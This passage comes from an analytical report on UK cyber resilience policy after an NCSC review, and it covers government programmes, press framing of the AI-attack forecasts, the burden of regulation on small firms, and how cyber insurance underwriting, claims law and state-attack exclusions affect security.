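There is a good economic case for using public money to find exposed devices. Once someone has worked out how to spot a particular type of exposed freezer controller, checking every other internet address in Britain costs very little, but no single shop would pay for the search. However, the NCSC already scans internet-connected devices in Britain and alerts their owners. Martin notes that the Budget didn't explain what NERV would do differently, and a spokesperson for the agency declined to comment. Faster alerts may well make little difference to owners who ignored earlier ones.

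Cyber Shield gets £60 million for its first phase, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response", which means AI agents that notice an attack and act on it. According to Martin's report on the launch, the NCSC will supply the platform and threat information, while security companies and open-source developers build agents to work inside organisations.

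This could help organisations that have no security staff, though ministers will have to decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake. As with JLR's loan, there is also a risk that companies will spend less of their own money because the state is spending more.

The two programmes cost little compared with the losses. If the £14.7 billion estimate is about right, preventing 0.9% of those losses would cover the programmes' cost within a year. But that cost works out at about £93 for each British employer, which is too little to replace a server.

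### The case against heavier rules for small firms

Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed. If forms, advice and an assessor cost £3,000 a year, a firm with 1,200 employees pays £2.50 per employee and a firm with 12 pays £250. If the small firm has a 2% chance each year of losing £50,000 to an attack, its expected loss is £1,000 a year, so it would pay £3,000 to avoid losing at most £1,000. Its owner would be right to object unless an attack would also do at least £100,000 of damage to other people.

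A security failure at a 12-person firm that looks after the computers of forty GP surgeries could easily cause widespread harm, while one at a village bakery almost certainly wouldn't. This is a strong argument for basing rules on how much depends on a firm rather than on how many people it employs. The Bill goes some way towards that by including critical suppliers.

The rules would also be hard to enforce. A regulator that inspected 10,000 employers a year would need 140 years to inspect all 1.4 million. In the meantime, honest firms would pay to comply, while careless ones could reasonably bet on never being inspected.

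Doing nothing also carries risks. Chatham House says that small firms have fewer financial and technical reserves, and that when they fail, larger networks can fail too. It recommends technical help and financial incentives. The government has chosen a modest version of this. DSIT (2026) says £90 million for cyber resilience will focus on small and medium-sized businesses and on priority sectors such as NHS suppliers.

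Small firms may face heavier rules anyway, from customers that have signed the Pledge. A supermarket can demand Cyber Essentials from its sandwich supplier without Parliament's approval, and it has little reason to consider whether the risk justifies the expense. Liability for software suppliers would burden the sandwich maker much less, because the duty to make the software safe would fall on the company that wrote it.

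## How the trade press and insurers responded

Most directors who heard of Horne's appeal learned of it from a news report, because few will read an 84-page review. Some will see his advice again on an insurance form. The form may influence them more, because an insurer can raise a careless firm's premium or refuse to cover it, while the NCSC can only advise.

### AI attacks or neglected basics

On 3 November, the NCSC gave journalists two stories to choose from. It put AI-powered attacks on infrastructure in the headline of its press release and "tech on the cheap" in the summary underneath.

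The Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), focuses on the attacks and gives the advice to update devices, limit administrator access and back up files in its last paragraph. The Reuters story, which Insurance Journal ran as *UK Must Expect AI-Powered Attack on Critical Infrastructure Within Two Years* (2026), also focuses on the attacks. Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) has the same focus, although its summary mentions outdated technology.

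Hinton's article in Cyber Insurance News, a trade website, opened with the four familiar ways attackers get into large organisations and mentioned the 2028 forecast further down. Three weeks later, the technology site ITPro published *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (O'Flaherty, 2026), a feature for security managers on technical debt and missing protections.

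There are too many exceptions to call this a split between general and specialist journalism. Infosecurity Magazine, which security professionals read, led with the AI threat in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* (Poireault, 2026) and called it "imminent" in the headline above the article. ITPro's first report, by Woollacott, had both stories in its headline but began with AI attacks. Bloomberg, a general business news agency, began with the coming rise in attacks and "willfully blind" firms.

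| Report | Main readers | What it leads with |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News (Associated Press) | General | AI attacks on infrastructure by 2028 |
| Insurance Journal (Reuters) | General, insurance | An AI attack on infrastructure within two years |
| Euronews | General | AI attacks on infrastructure by 2028 |
| Claims Journal (Bloomberg) | Business, insurance | A rise in attacks, and firms that ignore the risk |
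| Martin (The Record) | Security | An "unprecedented rise" in incidents |
| Poireault (Infosecurity Magazine) | Security | AI ransomware |
| Constantin (The Next Web) | Technology | AI ransomware by 2028 |
| Woollacott (ITPro, 3 November) | Technology | Repeated AI attacks within two years |
| Hinton (Cyber Insurance News) | Insurance | Four familiar ways in |
| O'Flaherty (ITPro, 25 November) | Technology | Old weaknesses that AI has exposed |

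Timing probably explains some of the pattern. Reuters wrote its story before Horne spoke ("is expected to say"), when the press release was the quickest guide to a long document. Hinton published that evening, and O'Flaherty had three weeks. A forecast is also more newsworthy than advice to install updates.

### How the framings compare with the Review

The NCSC did forecast an AI attack, so the news agencies' stories had a sound basis, but journalists changed some details when retelling them. The NCSC rated a ransomware attack involving AI malware "highly likely" by 2028. ABC News understated this forecast in its first sentence by calling the attacks "likely", a weaker term on the British probability scale, and overstated it in its headline by saying the UK "will" face them.

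Woollacott's word "repeated" is harder to justify. A single attack would fulfil the ransomware forecast, and "repeated" better fits the June forecast, which the NCSC rated only "likely". Woollacott also wrote that the attacks would probably come from hostile states. This seems to merge the ransomware forecast with a separate one, quoted by Constantin, that it was "highly likely" China, Russia and others would routinely use AI for geopolitical ends. Ransomware is mostly a criminal business, and a state could use AI for those ends entirely through spying.

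"Imminent" is an odd word for something that may be two years away. It is a much better fit for Horne's other forecast, that incidents will rise in the coming months.

The Associated Press also made a smaller error. It reported that the NCSC thinks AI is more likely to scale up existing tactics than to "find brand new vulnerabilities", but the NCSC was referring to new kinds of attack. The NCSC expects AI to find a great many new vulnerabilities, which is why it wants organisations to prepare for the patch wave. Someone who read only the Associated Press story might conclude that a firm with every current patch had little to fear from AI.

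The neglected-basics framing is closer to Horne's argument. Hinton's headline, that AI "didn't create" the weaknesses but revealed them, is nearly a quotation from Horne's introduction to the Review. It also matches the summary of the NCSC's chapter on AI, which is about speed, scale and efficiency. But a reader could take it to mean that little has changed, even though an old weakness is far more dangerous if an attacker can find it in minutes. By early December the NCSC was itself leading with AI, and wrote that the progress of the newest models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". O'Flaherty's headline is still accurate, though "accelerating" now describes a bigger change than it did in November.

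The framing matters quite a lot for directors. The owner of a carpet warehouse who reads about AI attacks on infrastructure by 2028 could reasonably conclude that only power stations need to worry and that the problem can wait a year, though Horne meant neither. If the owner read instead that most break-ins start with a stolen password or an unpatched gateway, they would at least know what to ask their IT supplier.

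### What the specialists added

The specialists in O'Flaherty's feature agreed with Horne. The headline quotes the view that AI is speeding up a problem organisations already had. According to the subheading, "longstanding security weaknesses" are getting harder for businesses to get away with. Horne had used a similar phrase, saying Britain had "got away with" cheap technology for decades.

In April, after Horne's CYBERUK speech, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* quoted Anthony Young, chief executive of the security company Bridewell, as saying that most businesses were "not well prepared" for sustained attacks by states. He said most were still struggling to put basic controls in place and to see everything on their networks. He also said that budgets were being squeezed "like never before", which left security managers to do more with fewer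 resources.

The last point usefully adds to Horne's fourth premise, because it moves the blame from the security team to whoever sets its budget. It may not be true of large companies, though. *Recovery And Insurability* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 84% of security and finance leaders in a survey by the accountancy firm PwC expected their cyber budgets to rise. PwC surveyed people in 71 countries, and more than a third worked for companies with revenue of at least $5 billion. Budgets could be growing at companies of that size while shrinking at a British council.

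Bridewell sells security advice and monitoring, including to operators of critical infrastructure, so Young benefits if organisations decide they are badly prepared. The same is true of many people journalists ask to comment on NCSC reports. Their agreement with Horne is weak evidence that he is right, since nearly everybody who sells security would agree with a call to buy more of it. Their knowledge of their own clients is more useful, but they rarely quantify it.

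### The missing reply from insurers

Insurance publications covered the Review, but no British insurer, broker or insurance association seems to have responded to it directly in the month after the launch.

Claims Journal and its sister title Insurance Journal both ran stories on 3 November, but they were republishing the Bloomberg and Reuters reports, neither of which quotes an insurer. Hinton's article is original journalism and covers an insurance angle that the agencies did not. However, it gives a journalist's view of what the Review means for insurers, and the only insurer's remark it reports was not about the Review.

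The closest thing to a reply came on 12 November, when the insurance broker NFP published its first annual report on business resilience, though the report was not a response to Horne. *Cyber the biggest misunderstood risk* (Simms, 2026) reports that 47% of the leaders of small and medium-sized British firms in NFP's survey felt "very prepared" for a cyber attack. If only about 3% of employers hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, that looks like overconfidence, although a firm can be well prepared without one. NFP earns commission on policies, so it too gains if firms come to think they have misunderstood the risk.

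Insurers may have kept quiet because the NCSC did not mention insurance in the Review, an omission Hinton noted. CyberSmart's *6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025) says the previous year's Review drew attention to the importance of cyber insurance and to the cover that often comes with Cyber Essentials. CyberSmart sells help with that certificate, so it had a commercial reason to notice the point.

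The omission need not mean that the NCSC no longer favours insurance. The agency published guidance on buying it in 2020, and in 2024 it worked with three insurance associations on advice for victims who are considering paying a ransom. The Review's advice was also mainly about keeping attackers out, which insurance does not do. Still, insurance is a strange thing to leave out of an appeal to boards about money, because insurers are among the few outsiders who already question companies about their security every year and charge them according to the answers.

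### The same basics on an insurance form

An *underwriter* is the person at an insurer who decides whether to cover a customer, on what terms and at what price. For a cyber policy, the underwriter usually starts with a form on which the customer describes its security. Hinton points out that the four routes behind 88% of incidents at large organisations line up with the controls insurers already ask about. These are typical questions:

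| Route | What an underwriter asks | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public-facing applications | How soon do you install critical patches? Do you run anything the supplier no longer supports? | "When we can", or an old web server that nobody may touch |
| Phishing | Do you filter email and train staff? How do you check a request to change bank details? | "We reply to the email" |
| Valid accounts | Who has to use multi-factor authentication, and what kind? | "Office staff, but not administrators" |
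| Remote services | Can anyone log in from outside with only a password? | "Just the contractor who looks after the servers" |

Hinton reports that insurers now need to ask which kind of multi-factor authentication a customer uses, since only some kinds stop phishing.

Most insurance forms also include questions about backups, which Cyber Essentials leaves out. Insurers ask because a cyber policy commonly covers the income a firm loses while its computers are down, so the size of a claim depends partly on whether the firm is back at work in three days or three months.

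Some insurers can check customers' answers by scanning their internet-facing systems much as an attacker would. Companies such as the German firm cysmo sell insurers cyber risk assessments. A scan might find a forgotten VPN gateway with a two-year-old flaw, but it can't show whether backups work or whether staff reuse passwords.

A bad answer can raise the premium. Suppose an underwriter thinks a food distributor has a 1% chance each year of a £1 million loss. The expected loss is £10,000 a year, and the premium has to be higher than that to cover the insurer's staff and profit. If the distributor also has an unsupported server exposed to the internet, and the underwriter thinks this doubles the chance of a loss, the expected loss rises to £20,000 a year.

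The underwriter might instead keep the price down and change the terms. The distributor might have to bear the first £50,000 of any loss instead of the first £10,000, or accept a lower limit for ransomware. The insurer might exclude losses that start on the old server, or offer cover on condition that the firm disconnects it within 60 days. This last option is the most useful for Horne's purposes because it is the only one that requires the firm to fix the problem.

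The American-Swiss insurer Chubb has had a "neglected software" clause since 2021. It gives customers 45 days to install a patch after the flaw becomes public. If an attacker uses the flaw after that, the customer bears a share of the loss, which increases at 90, 180 and 365 days. A firm that had ignored a flaw for nineteen months would be well past the last increase.

Forty-five days is generous compared with the 14 allowed by Cyber Essentials, and in October attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches came out. A firm that lost its website on the twentieth day would have broken the Cyber Essentials rule but could still have claimed in full under a clause like Chubb's. The clause penalises the long neglect Horne complained about, but it gives firms no reason to patch within days, which AI now seems to make necessary. It also does little to address equipment that will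 never get another patch, so for that the customer depends on the rest of the policy wording.

### When a wrong answer reduces a claim

Under the Insurance Act 2015, a British business has to give its insurer a "fair presentation" of the risk before it buys a policy. If it deliberately or recklessly misled the insurer, the insurer can cancel the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium, and the business may not discover this until after an attack.

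For an honest mistake, the result depends on what the insurer would have done if it had known the truth. If it would have refused cover, it can reject the claim but must return the premium. If it would have covered the firm on different terms, those terms apply. And if it would have charged more, it can reduce the payment in proportion:

payment = claim × (premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged)

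A firm that paid £8,000 for cover that should have cost £10,000 would therefore receive 80% of its claim. On a loss of £500,000, a wrong answer about, say, an old server would leave it £100,000 short.

In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court over a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The manufacturer had said that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators' access. After a ransomware attack, Travelers said it had found the protection only on the firewall and not on the server the attackers used. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

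The British Library was in a similar position before it was attacked, with multi-factor authentication on its cloud services but not on logins to its own servers. Someone filling in a form for an organisation like that could tick "yes" in good faith if they were thinking only of the cloud. To answer accurately, an organisation has to find out which systems have which protection, and many have never done that.

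The 2015 Act also protects customers. An insurer generally can't refuse a claim because the firm broke a policy condition that had no bearing on the loss. For example, a missing patch on a warehouse printer wouldn't justify refusing a claim about a stolen password, unless the attacker had used the printer to get further into the network.

### The policy that comes with Cyber Essentials

Many small firms get some cyber insurance without filling in a separate form. Hinton, citing NCSC guidance, writes that a British organisation with turnover under £20 million can get cyber liability cover with its Cyber Essentials certificate. IASME, which runs the scheme, arranges the policy.

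To qualify for the insurance, the organisation has to certify everything it runs. A wholesaler that certified its offices and left out its warehouse would get a certificate but no insurance. The rule is sensible, because attackers would probably get in through the part the firm left out.

The cover has long been limited to £25,000, about 13% of the government's estimate of the average cost of a significant attack on a business (almost £195,000). That would pay for a few days of specialist help, which could be very welcome to a business with eight employees, but it wouldn't keep a factory going through a month without orders.

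That cover would also have done little for the haulier that lost £390,000 in the first month after the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The haulier lost money because a customer stopped sending lorries, not because anyone had attacked its computers, so it would probably have had trouble claiming even with a far higher limit. Cyber policies can cover the failure of an IT supplier but less often cover the loss of a customer.

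The turnover limit is less important than it seems, because a firm with turnover of £25 million, which doesn't get the bundled policy, could lose many times £25,000 in an attack and needs proper cover anyway. The greater danger is that the owner of a smaller firm sees the word "insurance" on the certificate and doesn't look for further cover.

### Jaguar Land Rover's insurance

The NCSC used JLR as its case study of what an attack can cost but did not say whether the company had insurance. According to Insurance Business, which Hinton cites, Reuters reported that JLR had been negotiating cyber cover through the broker Lockton but had not finalised it.

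Nothing public shows why JLR had not completed its insurance purchase before the attack, so this does not prove neglect. The price may have been too high, the insurers may have wanted improvements first, or the attack may have come in the middle of an ordinary negotiation. Of these, only the second would tell us anything about JLR's security.

Insurance would have covered only part of JLR's loss, which the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate implies was more than £950 million. A hypothetical £300 million policy would have paid less than a third of that. Marks & Spencer, which was insured, received £100 million after its own attack in 2025, against an expected reduction in profits of about £300 million. The payment reduced the loss to shareholders, but the insurer's questions, whatever they were, had not prevented the attack.

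A policy would also have done very little for JLR's suppliers. It would have covered JLR's losses, so the suppliers would have gained only if the payout had restarted production sooner. JLR might have needed less help from the government, which backed a loan package after the attack.

### Exclusions for attacks by states

According to Horne's June figures, reported by RUSI, states were probably behind roughly 150 incidents involving critical infrastructure in a year. Many cyber policies exclude some attacks by states, so an infrastructure company's insurance may not cover such an incident.

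Insurers exclude state-backed cyber attacks because a state could damage thousands of companies in one afternoon, and an insurer might not have enough money to pay them all. Fire is easier to insure because a fire at a bakery in Leeds doesn't make one in Cardiff more likely, so premiums from thousands of bakeries can pay for the few that burn.

In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and destroyed data at large companies. The American drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion on its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded warlike acts. Courts in New Jersey ruled that the exclusion did not cover such an attack on a drugmaker far from any fighting, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024.

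Since 31 March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its insurers to exclude war and some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. The excluded attacks are those that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. Insurers outside Lloyd's write their own exclusions, some of which are broader.

Most of Horne's 150 or so incidents would probably still be covered under a clause that excludes only what Lloyd's requires. A spy who breaks into a water company and reads its email, for example, has not impaired the country's ability to function. Some incidents may have caused no loss to claim for, since Horne's teams had found breaches before the intruders' purpose was clear.

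The October attack on French shops, which France blamed on an Iranian unit, didn't stop the country from functioning, so an affected butcher whose policy had a Lloyd's-style clause would have a good case for payment. If the policy excluded any attack by a state, the butcher might get nothing.

The attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 came much closer. Constantin reports that the Review has a case study on the attack, which the UK and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's FSB security service. If it had worked, 500,000 people could have lost power in winter, and an insurer could plausibly argue that this would have impaired the state. Even without that argument, a frozen-food company caught in the blackout might have failed to recover its losses, because cyber policies commonly exclude failures of the public power supply, whoever causes them.

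Applying the exclusion also requires establishing who carried out the attack, and in an English court the insurer would have to prove that the exclusion applies. Some of the Lloyd's market's model clauses give weight to an official attribution by the government of the country where the computers are, but governments can take months to announce one, or never do. Nobody has publicly confirmed who was behind the November freezer attacks. Criminals and state-backed groups now use some of the same AI tools, which removes a clue that investigators used to rely on.

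A company that runs essential services should therefore read the exclusion before it relies on the policy. It might ask its broker whether it would be covered if a state's attack on someone else accidentally hit the company's systems, as happened to Merck. Only some of the model clauses allow cover in that case.

### Whether attackers needed AI

The 2026 evidence from insurers on how attackers get in is thin, though insurers ought to be a good source because they pay for the investigations. Hinton reports that Lauren Winchester of Travelers said attackers haven't needed AI to get in.

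Winchester's remark has some value because it goes slightly against the interests of Travelers, an insurer that could probably sell more policies by talking up AI attacks. The remark also fits Martin's 3 November report that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of newly found flaws.

But attackers who "haven't needed" AI may still have used it. Claims records may not show whether they did, since an investigator can establish that a criminal logged in with a stolen password without learning whether a chatbot wrote the email used to steal it.

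Claims also lag behind attacks because investigations can take months, so most of what insurers knew in the autumn came from attacks earlier in the year. If the "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC dates to September continues, it should start to appear in 2027 claims, and Winchester's remark will then be worth testing again.

### Whether insurance improves security

People in the industry often argue that insurance makes companies safer because the price gives them a reason to improve. There is some evidence that boards consider insurance when judging their security. PwC asked 3,934 business and technology leaders to choose the five measures that best show a cyber strategy is reducing risk. Hinton reports that 42% of chief executives and board members chose insurance premiums and the availability of cover, compared with 37% of security leaders. Chief executives and board members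 ranked only three measures higher, with compliance audits first at 50%.

A director who can't judge a technical report can understand that the insurance premium has doubled. A refusal of cover is even clearer, and it comes from an insurer that has no interest in expanding the IT department.

In the same survey, 47% of directors picked business continuity and recovery time as a measure, but only 39% of organisations had formal continuity plans.

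Insurers also provide direct help. *Cowbell launches AI agent to help SMEs tackle cyber risk* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the cyber insurer Cowbell has launched an AI adviser to help small and medium-sized firms find and fix their weaknesses. An insurer has a better reason than most suppliers to give good advice, because it pays claims when the advice fails. It is unclear whether small firms that ignore update reminders will listen to an AI adviser.

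The main counterargument is that most small firms have no cyber insurer to advise them. Helga Munger of Munich Re says fewer than one in ten small businesses in the UK and Europe buy cyber insurance (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *Most Small Firms Still Don't Buy Cyber Cover*). In the United States the share may be 20% to 30%. If Munger's figure holds for Britain, more than 1.2 million of its 1.4 million employers have no cyber insurance.

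Simms (2025) reported in *Survey finds over one-third of SMEs have not renewed standalone cyber cover* that nearly three-quarters of small and medium-sized British firms surveyed by the insurer Coalition had experienced a cyber incident in the past five years, but more than a third had not renewed standalone cyber cover. Some of these may have moved to a general business policy that includes a little cyber insurance. Others may have had an incident, found it cheaper than they feared and decided to take the risk.

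Brokers attribute the low take-up partly to a shortage of examples. At a trade event in October, they called for more education and more examples of attacks on small firms, according to *Broker Expo 2026* (Simms, 2026). The attacks on JLR and Marks & Spencer are well known, but owners of small businesses may not see the similarity to their own firms.

In November, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, was about to publish a plain-English insurance policy for small firms. A simpler policy should reach more of them. If the application form is also cut from fifty questions to five, each new customer will feel less pressure to improve their security. That may still be worthwhile, because five questions about passwords, patches and backups are a lot better than none.

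Cyber insurance rates have been falling, according to Hughes (2026), in *Cyber insurance growth challenged as rates fall and AI evolves*, which weakens insurers' ability to push customers to improve their security. For example, a 20% discount for good security saves £2,000 on a £10,000 premium but only £1,400 on a £7,000 one. In a falling market, customers who dislike one insurer's questions can also look for another that asks fewer. Rates are falling even though Horne forecasts an unprecedented rise in incidents, so either insurers don't expect the rise to cost them much or they are competing too hard to price it in.

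Even fairly priced insurance would encourage firms to adopt basic protections much more than to replace old technology. Multi-factor authentication costs little to turn on, so a £2,000 discount could be enough to persuade a firm to do it. In the earlier example, replacing the factory's old steel press cost £28,500 a year more than isolating it. No discount on a £20,000 premium could cover that difference, and an underwriter would probably accept isolation anyway.

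Insurance also addresses only one of the two reasons organisations might underinvest in security. A premium is an outsider's estimate of what an attack would cost the customer, which should help a board that has misjudged its own risk. It doesn't include other people's losses, except where they could sue the customer. If JLR had bought a policy, the price would have depended on JLR's expected losses and left out most of the losses to its about 5,000 affected suppliers and dealers.

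Experience since the retail attacks suggests that fear can lead companies to spend more on cyber security without spending wisely. *Most UK Retailers Hit By Cyber Disruption Say They Overspend On Cyber* (Hinton, 2026) reports on Marsh's survey of 350 senior executives at retailers in Britain. Among those whose companies had been through a major cyber disruption, 64% said they were overinvesting in resilience, by which Marsh meant spending too much for poor returns, and 14% said they were underinvesting. Darren Pidwell, group insurance director at Kingfisher, which owns B&Q, recalled that "cost didn't seem to be an issue" as retailers rushed to avoid being the next in the headlines. He doubted whether they had understood their risks and controls first.

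A good underwriter's questions might have helped them with that. Marsh, which sells insurance and advice, thinks the best measure of the spending is how fast a company can recover. Its view partly reflects its commercial interest, since recovery time largely determines the size of a claim. But the British Library and JLR both suffered most from the weeks and months when they couldn't work normally, so their experience supports the insurers' priorities here.

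The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how insurers treat their customers, is preparing a report on the take-up of cyber insurance, and its director of insurance, Chris Knight, gave an update on its progress in October (Simms, 2026, *FCA’s Knight updates on cyber insurance report*). The report may provide better evidence on the British market, but take-up figures alone won't show whether insured firms become safer. That would require following the same firms before and after they bought a policy. Insurers are best placed to do this because they see the answers on the forms every year.
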